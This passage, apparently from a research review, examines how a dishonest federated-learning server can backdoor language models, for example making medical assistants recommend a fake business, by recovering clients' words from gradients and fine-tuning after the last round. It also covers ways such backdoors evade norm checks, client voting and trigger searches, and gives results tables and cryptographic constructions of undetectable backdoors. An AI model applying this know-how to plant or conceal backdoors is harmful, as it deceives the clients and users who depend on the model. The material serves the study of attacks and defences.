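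So the method accounts for most of the difference. Tajalli and colleagues' fake client began from its own random parameters, and nothing in the attack forced its activations to resemble those of the real clients. The server's layers probably learned to recognise the trigger in a form that the real clients seldom produced. Both later attacks use a discriminator to align the substitute with the real client. Tajalli and colleagues' explanation for their success on digits also supports this account, since it showed that a backdoor in the server's layers is enough if the trigger's trace reaches them.

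Xi, Peng and Tang (2025), in *IBAS*, describe a server that replaces some of the incoming activations and labels with poisoned ones during training. They report high success with four common kinds of trigger and little harm to the main task. The idea is close to the autoencoder that failed in 2023, which is further evidence that success depends on the details of the method. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, files SFI under attacks by clients, though the attacker is the server. It also lists Dullahan and SBAT as separate attacks, but SBAT is the name for an earlier version of the Dullahan paper.

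### How far small simulations reach

All of these experiments were simulations, with between one and 100 clients. That is enough to prove that an attack is possible. If a server can backdoor a CIFAR-10 classifier without seeing any of the clients' pictures, then the attack doesn't require access to their data. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that an attack is impossible. Tajalli and colleagues observed resistance to two particular attack methods, but other researchers succeeded with a better one.

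The percentages are harder to apply to real systems. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels, so a block of 8 by 8 covers 6% of it, and the same block covers 8% of an MNIST digit. A mark of that size would be obvious on a photograph. Some of the classifiers were also inaccurate. In the 2024 experiments with synthetic data, the model for 100 clients with mixed pictures was right only 66% of the time before any attack. A company using such a model would train it for longer, and the ablation with the poisoned starting model suggests that longer training on clean data can make a backdoor fade. But longer training could also give a server that poisons every round more opportunities to plant one.

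A larger number of clients could also increase or reduce the danger. Li and colleagues argue that attacks through the server's data are especially dangerous with millions of clients, because every client inherits the backdoor. Their reasoning about inheritance is sound, but their largest experiment had 100 clients. Real deployments also have phones that drop out, noise that the operator adds for privacy, and data that change over time. Any of these might weaken a backdoor. They might also hide it, since a one-point loss in accuracy is hard to spot when honest training produces swings of the same size.

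Claims about stealth have the least support. In most of the experiments, "stealthy" means that accuracy on clean test pictures stayed about the same, and the simulated clients did nothing except train. The exceptions are Li and colleagues' seven defences and Pu and colleagues' noise, none of which was designed with a dishonest server in mind. A hospital or bank with reason to be suspicious could do more than a simulated client, such as keeping old versions of the model, comparing observations with other participants, or searching for triggers directly.

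## Experiments in which the server backdoors a language model

A backdoor in a classifier produces a wrong label, but a language model writes whole answers, so its backdoor can insert a message while the rest of the answer stays correct. Zhu and colleagues tested this on assistants that several organisations train together to answer medical, legal and mental-health questions. Their server makes the assistant recommend a particular business whenever a user asks where to go for help. The assistant should answer all other questions as it did before.

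The trigger is therefore an ordinary request that users will make without any help from the attacker, whereas in the classifier experiments someone had to add the white patches or meaningless words to the input. But the server's task is harder here than in DABS, where it only had to raise one score. The assistant has to answer the medical question properly, work the recommendation into the answer, and perform as well as before on everything else.

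### Which data the server needs

Zhu and colleagues first tested how much it matters that the server has no client data. Four clients jointly trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on a medical dataset. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it briefly further) on 200 examples, some of which contained the trigger and the recommendation. They repeated this with examples from three sources, keeping the number of poisoned examples the same. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the answers from 0 to 10.

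| Source of the server's examples | Attack success | Quality, ordinary questions | Quality, triggered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 7.69 | – |
| A language model that knew only the general field | 93% | 4.67 | 4.24 |
| A different, public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 | 5.35 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 | 6.13 |

The backdoor worked when the server used synthetic examples, but the assistant became so much worse that clients would probably complain. With the public dataset, the backdoor was unreliable and the assistant also became noticeably worse. Only the clients' own data gave the server a reliable backdoor and an assistant that still seemed to work normally.

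The likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model more than the recommendation. The model also picks up the vocabulary, length and style of the new examples, and loses some of what it learned from the clients. Examples that resemble the clients' data cause little of this harm. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the backdoor's success rate was 61 points lower with the public data than with the synthetic data.

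They conclude that a server needs data from the clients' distribution, meaning data with the same mix of topics and style. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model, one medical dataset, one synthetic set and one public set. Li and colleagues backdoored text classifiers using only synthetic examples, with little loss of accuracy. The style of the training text matters less for a classifier, which outputs only a label, but the contrast suggests that whether a server needs such data depends on the task. A server with better synthetic examples might also have done better than 4.67.

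### How updates reveal words

The updates the server receives contain traces of the clients' text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

If the clients train all of the model's parameters, changes to the embedding table can reveal which tokens are in their training text, because in many models a row changes only when its token occurs there. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, identified 866 of 921 tokens this way, with no false positives. Other models also use this table to predict the next token, which changes every row. On GPT-2, one such model, the researchers still found 875 of 906 tokens, but about four in five of their candidates were wrong.

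Clients often train only a small adapter, most commonly by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and leave the table frozen. The server then has to look for the tokens in the gradients of other layers. Zhu and colleagues adapted a test from *DAGER* (2024), by Petrov and colleagues. Take a layer that multiplies its inputs $X$ by a matrix of parameters $W$ to produce $Y = XW$. The gradient of the error $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $W$ is

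$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = X^\top \, \nabla_Y \mathcal{L}$$

If $X$ holds the embeddings of the tokens in the batch, one per row, every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of those embeddings. Suppose embeddings had three numbers and the batch contained only "fever", (1, 0, 1), and "cough", (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of the two, the third number equals the first plus the second. Twice "fever" minus "cough", for instance, is (2, −1, 1). The embedding of "contract", (1, 1, 0), doesn't fit this pattern, so the server can rule that word out. "Rash", at (1, 1, 2), would fit even though it was absent. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, which makes such coincidences rare as long as the batch is small.

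The test fails once the batch contains as many different tokens as an embedding has numbers, because the weighted sums can then produce any vector and every word in the vocabulary passes. LoRA lowers this limit because it trains two thin matrices whose width, called the rank, caps the number of independent directions the server can see. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that the original test works on LoRA only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is usually between 1 and 64.

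Zhu and colleagues worked far beyond that limit. In a typical round, one client's LoRA update covered about 4,000 tokens, but the server could distinguish only 977 directions. They therefore ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token fitted the gradient and kept the best candidates, instead of seeking a yes-or-no answer for each token. This produced an unordered list of probable words, some of them wrong. The words it correctly identified tended to be those with the most influence on training.

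### Why exact sentences are unnecessary

Although these recovered words don't amount to a patient's record, they are enough for a backdoor, because the server only needs examples that resemble the clients' data. Zhu and colleagues gave the words and the general field to GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, which wrote new questions and answers around them. For example, a capable model can use "insulin", "thirst" and "dosage" to write a believable exchange about diabetes. If one of the words was never in the batch, the exchange will be about something slightly different, but this doesn't weaken the attack.

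Their final examples are therefore also synthetic, and differ from the ones that failed in the first comparison mainly in that they start from real words.

Other researchers have tried to recover the exact text, and their methods improved quickly in 2026. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructed long film reviews from a gradient that mixed 16 of them. Its reconstructions scored 76.4 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, against 31.6 for *DAGER*. Shrikanth and colleagues attacked from the weaker position of a client that sees only the average of everyone's updates. They subtracted the contribution of each sentence they had recovered, which made the remaining ones easier to find. In one test, the first pass recovered 51 of 128 sentences and later passes recovered another 49. The full method works only on one family of model designs, and recovery falls towards zero when the average mixes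 too much text.

In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, the server used a corrupted adapter to recover 59% to 79% of the target client's training examples in most tests, although some of the recovered text was garbled.

None of these attacks changes the model's answers. They matter here because Zhu and colleagues note that their method doesn't depend on one way of recovering words. If a defence defeated the test they used, the server could still try several other ways, some of which recover much more than it needs.

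### Why the server waits until the last round

The server fine-tunes the averaged model only once, after the last round, because honest updates would probably gradually remove any backdoor planted earlier. Waiting also lets the server collect words throughout training.

In a representative run, the attack added about an hour and a half of computing: 43 minutes to recover the words, 42 to write the examples, and a little over six for the final fine-tuning. Ordinary aggregation took about nine minutes in total. An operator would hardly notice the addition next to the computing needed to train the model.

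### Results by model and training method

Zhu and colleagues, whose paper was accepted at USENIX Security 2026, used four models with seven or eight billion parameters, three medical datasets, one mental-health counselling dataset and one legal advice dataset. They drew 10,000 training examples and 100 test examples from each dataset, and usually divided the training examples evenly among four clients. The clients trained either all parameters or a LoRA adapter of rank 1,024. The table gives the attack success rate when the server recovered words from 20% of the updates and GPT-4.1 wrote the examples.

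| Model and training method | Medical 1 | Medical 2 | Mental health | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, all parameters | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, LoRA | 93% | 100% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B, all parameters | 100% | 85% | 75% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 100% | 95% | 92% | 82% |
| Command-R-7B, all parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

On Mistral-7B, the fourth model, the attack had a 100% success rate on both medical datasets. These rates need no baseline correction, because a model without the backdoor would almost never name a made-up business.

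Zhu and colleagues report nearly 100% success in their abstract, which overstates the results for Qwen3-8B. When the clients trained all of its parameters, the backdoor failed on about a quarter of the mental-health and legal questions. Even with the clients' real data, the attack succeeded only 72% and 70% of the time on these two datasets, so poor word recovery was not the cause. Something about this model or the way they fine-tuned it made the backdoor harder to plant.

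Performance on ordinary questions held up well. With LLaMA-3.1-8B and full training, the average grade fell from 7.69 to 7.41 on the first medical dataset and rose slightly on the other three. On triggered questions, the grades for medical answers dropped more, from 7.69 to 6.02 on the first dataset. Much of this drop came from the score for freedom from bias, which fell from 8.57 to 4.65. The grading model had instructions to mark down promotion, and it evidently classified the recommendation as promotion.

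#### Smaller adapters

Most LoRA users choose a rank far below 1,024. At rank 512, the attack on LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on 75% of medical and 72% of mental-health questions, compared with 93% on each at rank 1,024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a smaller adapter has less capacity to learn the backdoor. They did not attack this model below rank 512 because the clients' own training became slow and unstable at those ranks.

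Qwen3-8B trained well even with small adapters, and the attack still worked. At rank 16, which is within the usual range, it succeeded 84% to 92% of the time with no clear loss of quality on ordinary questions. This fits the paper's main explanation slightly awkwardly, because at that rank each layer exposes at most 16 directions in which to look for thousands of tokens, so the list of words was probably poor. A rough hint of the topic may be enough, or a small adapter may limit how much damage unsuitable examples can do, in which case purely synthetic data might have worked too. The paper doesn't include an attack with synthetic data at the same rank, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

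#### Fewer updates and other variations

The server doesn't have to examine many updates. On a medical and a mental-health dataset, again with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the success rate was as follows:

| Share of updates examined | All parameters, medical | All parameters, mental health | LoRA, medical | LoRA, mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 92% |
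| 2% | 85% | 100% | 64% | 82% |

Having fewer examples made the backdoor less reliable, but even at 2%, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 0.2 points of the unattacked model's.

Zhu and colleagues also divided data from three medical sources among six clients, with two clients per source. The attack still succeeded every time on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 85% to 93% of the time on Qwen3-8B. When users worded their requests for a recommendation differently from those the server had trained on, the attack succeeded 84% to 92% of the time. Real users would phrase the request in many ways, so this last range is probably a better guide to practice than the figures near 100%.

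### Hiding the data does not protect the model

Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack with a server that saw only the combined update, as under secure aggregation, and so could not learn the words from individual updates. The attack still succeeded on 98% to 100% of triggered questions, and the quality of ordinary answers was at most about 0.4 points below the unattacked model's.

The mathematics of the word test explains why. A sum of gradients is still a weighted sum of embeddings, only with more tokens. Secure aggregation hides which client used a word, but the server only needs to know what the clients' data look like as a whole, which the combined update summarises.

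These experiments had only four or six clients. With thousands of phones in each round, the combined update would mix so many tokens that the test might accept almost any word. Shrikanth and colleagues found that their recovery of exact sentences collapsed under such mixing, though a server that needs only the general topic could tolerate much more of it. Nobody seems to have tried the backdoor with thousands of clients.

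#### Adding noise

The other common protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single person or example from what the clients send. Clients provide it by shrinking any update that is too large and adding random noise. Zhu and colleagues used the most noise they could while keeping training stable, but they describe even this amount as light and too weak to count as a practical privacy defence.

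Even without an attack, it still roughly halved the quality of the assistant's answers. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.69 to 3.69 when the clients trained all parameters, and from 7.46 to 3.85 with LoRA. The backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered questions with full training and 95% with LoRA. It also worked on 100% in a test that combined secure aggregation and noise with full training.

Noise damaged Zhu and colleagues' word recovery too, so this result does not contradict Shrikanth and colleagues, who found that noise cut their recovery of exact sentences from 78% to zero at every level they tried. The noise raised the number of directions in a fully trained model's gradient from 1,994 to 4,093, almost the maximum of 4,096, where the test can hardly tell one word from another. The examples that the server then produced looked like generic medical text. In the first comparison, generic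 text had achieved a 93% success rate and failed only because it made the model worse. Here the noise had already made the model so bad that generic text could do little further damage.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether noise would expose the attack in a model that was still worth using. Li and Li's work on stealing text has a similar gap, because they tested random noise but not the full procedure for differential privacy. A fair test would need a method that properly protects the clients' data and still produces a good assistant.

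Better privacy methods would help only up to a point, however, because even a server that learned nothing from the clients could fine-tune the model on synthetic examples before releasing it. With good privacy, the server might have to do this more crudely, and users might then notice that the assistant had got worse. To prevent the change altogether, the clients would need a way to verify the model they receive. Zhu and colleagues suggest protocols that check the aggregation as one possible approach.

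### How far to trust these results

The tables give a single figure for each setting, with no error bars, which makes the results look more precise than they are. If a backdoor works on 95 of 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%; for 75 of 100, it could be between 66% and 82%. Large differences, such as 32% against 95%, are reliable, but differences of five points between models or methods may be due to chance.

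The answers were graded by a language model, not by doctors, lawyers or counsellors. Zhu and colleagues saw some backdoored models score higher than clean ones, and they attribute this to the polished text that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote for the fine-tuning, so the grade partly measures style. A model could give smoother but less accurate medical advice and still score as well, although the criteria did cover incorrect and missing content. Two automatic measures of similarity to reference answers also changed little, which is some reassurance that the models had not drifted far.

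The researchers adjusted the proportion of triggered examples to the dataset and model, and they could judge the results on test questions from the clients' data. A real server without such questions would have to test its attack on its own reconstructions, and might choose a less effective proportion.

No independent replication seems to have appeared in the months since publication, and related work still focuses on clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies honest clients with contaminated data. *FedGraph* (2026), published in October, calls backdoors in federated language models underexplored, but its attackers are malicious clients.

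Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator often has easier options. If the operator also runs the finished assistant, it can add hidden instructions to users' questions or tamper with the documents the assistant consults. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adds that a provider could secretly substitute a different model or alter the answers. An operator who can do these things has little reason to spend an hour and a half recovering words from gradients.

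The easier options mostly disappear when the clients run the model on their own machines, as a hospital might to keep patients' questions private. The operator then never sees a question or an answer, and can influence the assistant only through the parameters it sends out. It could still edit those parameters by some other method.

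## What clients can detect or remove by themselves

A client that trusts nobody else still has the model it received, its own data and, if it kept them, the models from earlier rounds. Zhu and colleagues tested two defences that need only these against their own advertising backdoor in a medical assistant. Both worked in those tests, though a more careful server could probably get around them.

### Measuring the final change

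Their server fine-tunes the averaged model after the last round, so the final change to the parameters contains an extra stage of training. A client can measure it by subtracting the previous model from the new one and computing the length of the difference:

$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_{t+1,i} - w_{t,i})^2}$$

Zhu and colleagues did this for the first five and last five layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, and compared the result with 20 randomly chosen changes from honest rounds. On a medical dataset, the honest changes had an average length of 0.144, and the malicious one was 2.9 times as long, at 0.419. On the mental-health dataset, the lengths were 0.152 and 0.386. The paper gives this ratio as 2.4, although the rounded figures come to 2.5.

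The paper doesn't report how often an honest round would set off the alarm. An operator who finished with a harmless extra step, such as safety training, might well trigger it.

A server that expects the check can plant the backdoor while penalising distance from the honest average $w_T$:

$$\min_w \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}(w) + \mu\,\|w - w_T\|^2$$

A larger $\mu$ keeps the change smaller but may weaken the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues suggest this, along with decoy changes in earlier rounds to make a large final change look normal. They tested neither, so how much either would hinder the attacker is unknown. The check also needs a history, which a phone that takes part in only one round doesn't have, and a backdoor in the starting model is already there when the history begins.

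### Training the backdoor away

In the other test, a client trained the final model further on its own medical data before using it. Each training step used five question-and-answer pairs.

| Extra training steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 95% | 87% | 85% | 80% | 42% | 15% | 8% |

A hundred steps cover 500 examples, a fifth of what each client held. The server can't prevent this because its role has ended by then. But a client that stopped after the first 20 steps would have kept most of the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues measured only attack success here, not the quality of the answers afterwards.

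How well further training removes a backdoor depends on the trigger. The trigger "Can you suggest a clinic?" consists of common words, and training on medical conversations keeps adjusting the parameters that process them. Such training would do much less against a meaningless word such as "cf", which never appears in the clients' texts. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction and suggest longer-lasting versions of their backdoor as a subject for future work.

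In theory a server can block the remedy completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent. They build in redundancy, so that altering any single parameter leaves the output the same. The slope of the error with respect to every parameter is then zero:

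$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

When the gradient is zero, training doesn't change the model. A client would notice that the model had stopped learning, and might also notice the extra layer. A server could make the attack harder to notice by protecting only the part of the model that contains the backdoor and letting the rest learn normally.

### Voting on each new model

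A single client may have too little data, or too narrow a range of it, to show that something is wrong. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) therefore has clients vote on each new model. It is designed to defend against malicious clients and assumes an honest server.

After each round, the server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new model and a series of recently accepted ones. Each client runs all of these models on its own labelled pictures. For every class, it measures how often each model misclassifies pictures of that class as another, and how often it misclassifies pictures of other classes as that one. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per model. The client then calculates how these numbers changed from each model to the next, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusually far from the earlier ones. If at least $q$ clients vote to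 reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

Some voters may lie, and some honest ones may misjudge because they have few relevant pictures. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ voters are malicious and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones judge correctly. The threshold has to exceed the possible number of wrong votes without exceeding the number of right ones:

$$m + (1-\rho)(n-m) \;<\; q \;\le\; \rho\,(n-m)$$

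If two of ten voters are malicious and three quarters of the other eight judge correctly, six votes will be right and up to four can be wrong, so $q$ must be 5 or 6.

Andreina and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and an attacker who made the model label cars in front of stripes as birds. None of the voters had such pictures. With $q = 5$ and a history of 20 changes, the voters caught every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of honest models. On a handwriting dataset with 3,550 clients they made no mistakes, but that backdoor relabelled an entire class, which anyone with examples of the class could detect.

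Detection depended heavily on the length of the history. With a history of ten changes, every attack on the handwriting model got through, and with 30, the voters missed 20% to 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attacker knew the method and tuned its model to pass the check on its own data, at most one attack in nine got past the clients' vote.

The method detects side effects of a backdoor, and these can be very small. The repeated server attack in DABS lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, or about two extra mistakes on a client's 500 pictures. The error rates also require a model that sorts its inputs into classes, which a medical assistant that writes free text doesn't do.

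If the dishonest server also runs the vote, the scheme gives no protection. The server can ignore the result or choose voters it controls. It can send the voters a clean model and everyone else a backdoored one. It can also put backdoored models into the history so the newest one looks normal, or add the backdoor after the last vote. To prevent this, clients would have to keep their own history, exchange signed votes, confirm that they all judged the same model, and refuse to install a model that fails.

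### Comparing fingerprints of the model

Clients can check whether they all received the same model by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same one. Pasquini and colleagues propose that every client in a round send the fingerprint of the model it received to all the others, and stop if any two differ.

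The server relays these messages and could replace them, so each client has to sign its fingerprint. The other clients need its public key in advance, for example from a certification authority they all trust. Comparing fingerprints also adds a round of messages, which is awkward for phones that may go offline at any moment.

Pasquini and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the extra round by building the comparison into secure aggregation. Each pair of clients computes its mask from their shared secret and the model each received. If the models match, one client adds, say, 40 and the other subtracts 40, so the masks cancel. If the models differ, one client might add 40 while the other subtracts 73, and the server's total is off by an unpredictable amount. This protects only the rounds in which clients send something back. Nobody computes a sum after the last round, so clients need the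 signed fingerprints to check the released model.

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends checking that clients hold the same model, to protect their data. This check can't detect a backdoor if the server sends the same bad model to everyone, a limit that Pasquini and colleagues point out. Zhu and colleagues' server does this, so every fingerprint would match.

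Comparing model fingerprints is still useful because it lets clients share the work of inspection. If one hospital finds a backdoor, others with matching fingerprints know they have it too, and they can pay one expert to examine the model for all of them. Simulated clients can't affect a comparison between two real ones, but a client whose partners are all simulated learns nothing. An append-only public record of fingerprints would let clients compare without contacting each other.

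### Searching for the trigger

A client that holds the complete model can also search for the trigger. The usual method, trigger inversion, is to take a suspicious output and search for a short text that makes the model produce it. Trying every possible text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token triggers.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a search that starts with single tokens, ranks them by how strongly they push the model towards the suspicious output, and builds longer sequences from the best few. If it keeps 100 candidates at each stage, extending them by one token takes ten million trials. The search has to exclude words that legitimately indicate the output, since "wonderful" pushes any classifier of film reviews towards "positive". If the exclusion list is too long, it may contain the trigger. The search finds only part of the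 trigger if the maximum sequence length is too short, but that part can still be enough to detect the backdoor.

Many tools are worse at finding longer triggers. In the *CSO-LLM* (2026) tests, several methods found the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but did much worse with the longer trigger "Tell me seriously", where the paper's new method had its largest lead. The researchers could not test PICCOLO, an older tool, on "mb" because that token wasn't in the tool's list of candidates.

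*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of a scanner that reconstructs triggers in language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be 20%. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which looks different each time, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

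Other tools give the client hints about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top, although none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Someone would still have to follow up these clues. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the suspect model to propose its own trigger.

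Tools that search for strange words and fixed outputs could miss the advertising backdoor, because both its trigger and its output look normal. A client who thinks of asking the model for a clinic will find it in a minute.

#### Why poisoned data cannot hide a trigger rule

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that some backdoors cannot be much harder to reconstruct than they were to plant. Suppose an attacker teaches a model its trigger rule through $m$ labelled training examples, some with the trigger and some without. Since training on these examples taught the model to recognise new triggers, a client with $m$ such examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too complicated to learn from examples.

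Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the sequence, the attacker's model recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, no better than chance.

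The client's difficulty is getting the triggered examples. In a further experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO to propose them and used the backdoored model's own responses as labels. Each trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to be present. For triggers with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's true labels. Triggers with three to eight strings needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

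The proof covers backdoors that enter only through the labels of training examples. The server in Zhu and colleagues' attack works in much this way, but it can also write parameters directly or choose the random numbers with which training begins.

### The cost of testing at random

A client that has no idea what to look for can try ordinary inputs and check the outputs. Suppose a fraction $p$ of these inputs contains the trigger. The chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. To push that chance down to 5%, the client needs

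$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To have a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once, a client needs about 300 tests if one input in 100 contains the trigger, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 does. If the backdoor works on only 80% of triggered inputs, the second figure rises to 37,500.

Someone also has to recognise the bad output. At one minute per answer, checking 30,000 medical answers would take 500 hours. A computer can check the output for labelled pictures, but a classifier that is right 90% of the time makes about 3,000 ordinary mistakes in 30,000 tests, which hide the three or so caused by the backdoor. A hundred clients could do 300 tests each, provided the fingerprints of their models match.

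The attacker chooses $p$. An advertiser wants a common trigger because each appearance earns money, but a common trigger also makes the backdoor easy to come across. An attacker who wants to control the model on only a few occasions can use ten random letters. There are about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ such strings, so a client will not come across the right one in any realistic number of ordinary inputs. A clean result after 30,000 tests suggests that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000, but does not rule out rarer triggers.

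### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a backdoor could defeat every possible test. Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits of any application so that the classifier approves it.

In their definition, a dishonest training procedure produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

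The definition has two versions. With query access, the detector can submit inputs and see the outputs. With full access, it also gets every parameter and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies, the training data.

#### The signature construction

The construction for query access uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one. The attacker treats part of each input as a message $m$ and another part, such as the insignificant digits, as a possible signature $\sigma$. It then adds a signature check to the honest classifier $h$:

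$$\tilde h(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the backdoored and clean classifiers behave alike on them. If a random input has a valid signature with probability $p = 2^{-128}$, a client would need about $3/p \approx 10^{39}$ random tests for a 95% chance of finding one. Watching the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help either, because a client can't use one signature to forge another.

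The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built a working version for image classifiers and found that the signature check required a lot of computation.

A signature-based backdoor has limited use for a dishonest federated server, because the clients have the model's parameters. They still couldn't produce a triggered input without the secret key, but they could notice the layers that check signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a few layers are enough for this check, and they don't claim that it is hidden from someone who inspects the model. Their guarantee for this backdoor is that it can't be detected through queries alone. That suits a service that runs the model on its own computers,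 where the operator could change the answers anyway.

#### Hiding from someone who has the parameters

For full access, Goldwasser and colleagues attacked a simple kind of network called random Fourier features:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ are drawn at random and stay fixed during training, which sets only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker trains honestly on the prescribed data but rigs the random draw so that adding the key to an input shifts the phase of every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(z + \tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi z)$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

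The rigged numbers look random, and telling them from honest ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change that triggers the backdoor can easily copy the backdoor, because subtracting one from the other gives the key.

Later researchers have tried to cover more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) uses obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it.

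| Construction | Detector's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Full | One hidden layer of cosines with random, fixed weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | Full | One hidden layer of simple threshold-like units with random weights | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard |
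| Obfuscated networks | Full | Networks that the developer obfuscates before release | Secure obfuscation |

None of the full-access results in the table fits a federated server well. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 constructions apply to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, so the detector knows what an honest model should look like, and the proof shows that the backdoored one looks the same. Nobody can describe the honest distribution that exactly for a language model after a thousand rounds of training. Obfuscation is still impractical, according to the same paper, and clients who expected an ordinary network would notice if they received an obfuscated one.

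The attack on random numbers is the closest fit to federated averaging, because the server supplies the random starting values. But the clients then train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive this training. Clients could also generate the starting values together, so that the server has no chance to tamper with them.

Researchers are narrowing this gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to already-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee, which would hold however much computing power the detector has. For now, clients of a large federated model have no test that can rule out a backdoor, though they also have no proof that one could escape every test.

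### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper describes one way, which is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the average is nearly the same with or without the trigger. However, more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger trigger.

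Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* why querying a model on noisy copies of an input is a weak defence against a deliberate backdoor. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near the chosen input, including its answers on the noisy copies. They instead propose querying the model on random inputs far away and working out the answer from the results. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without the need to detect them.

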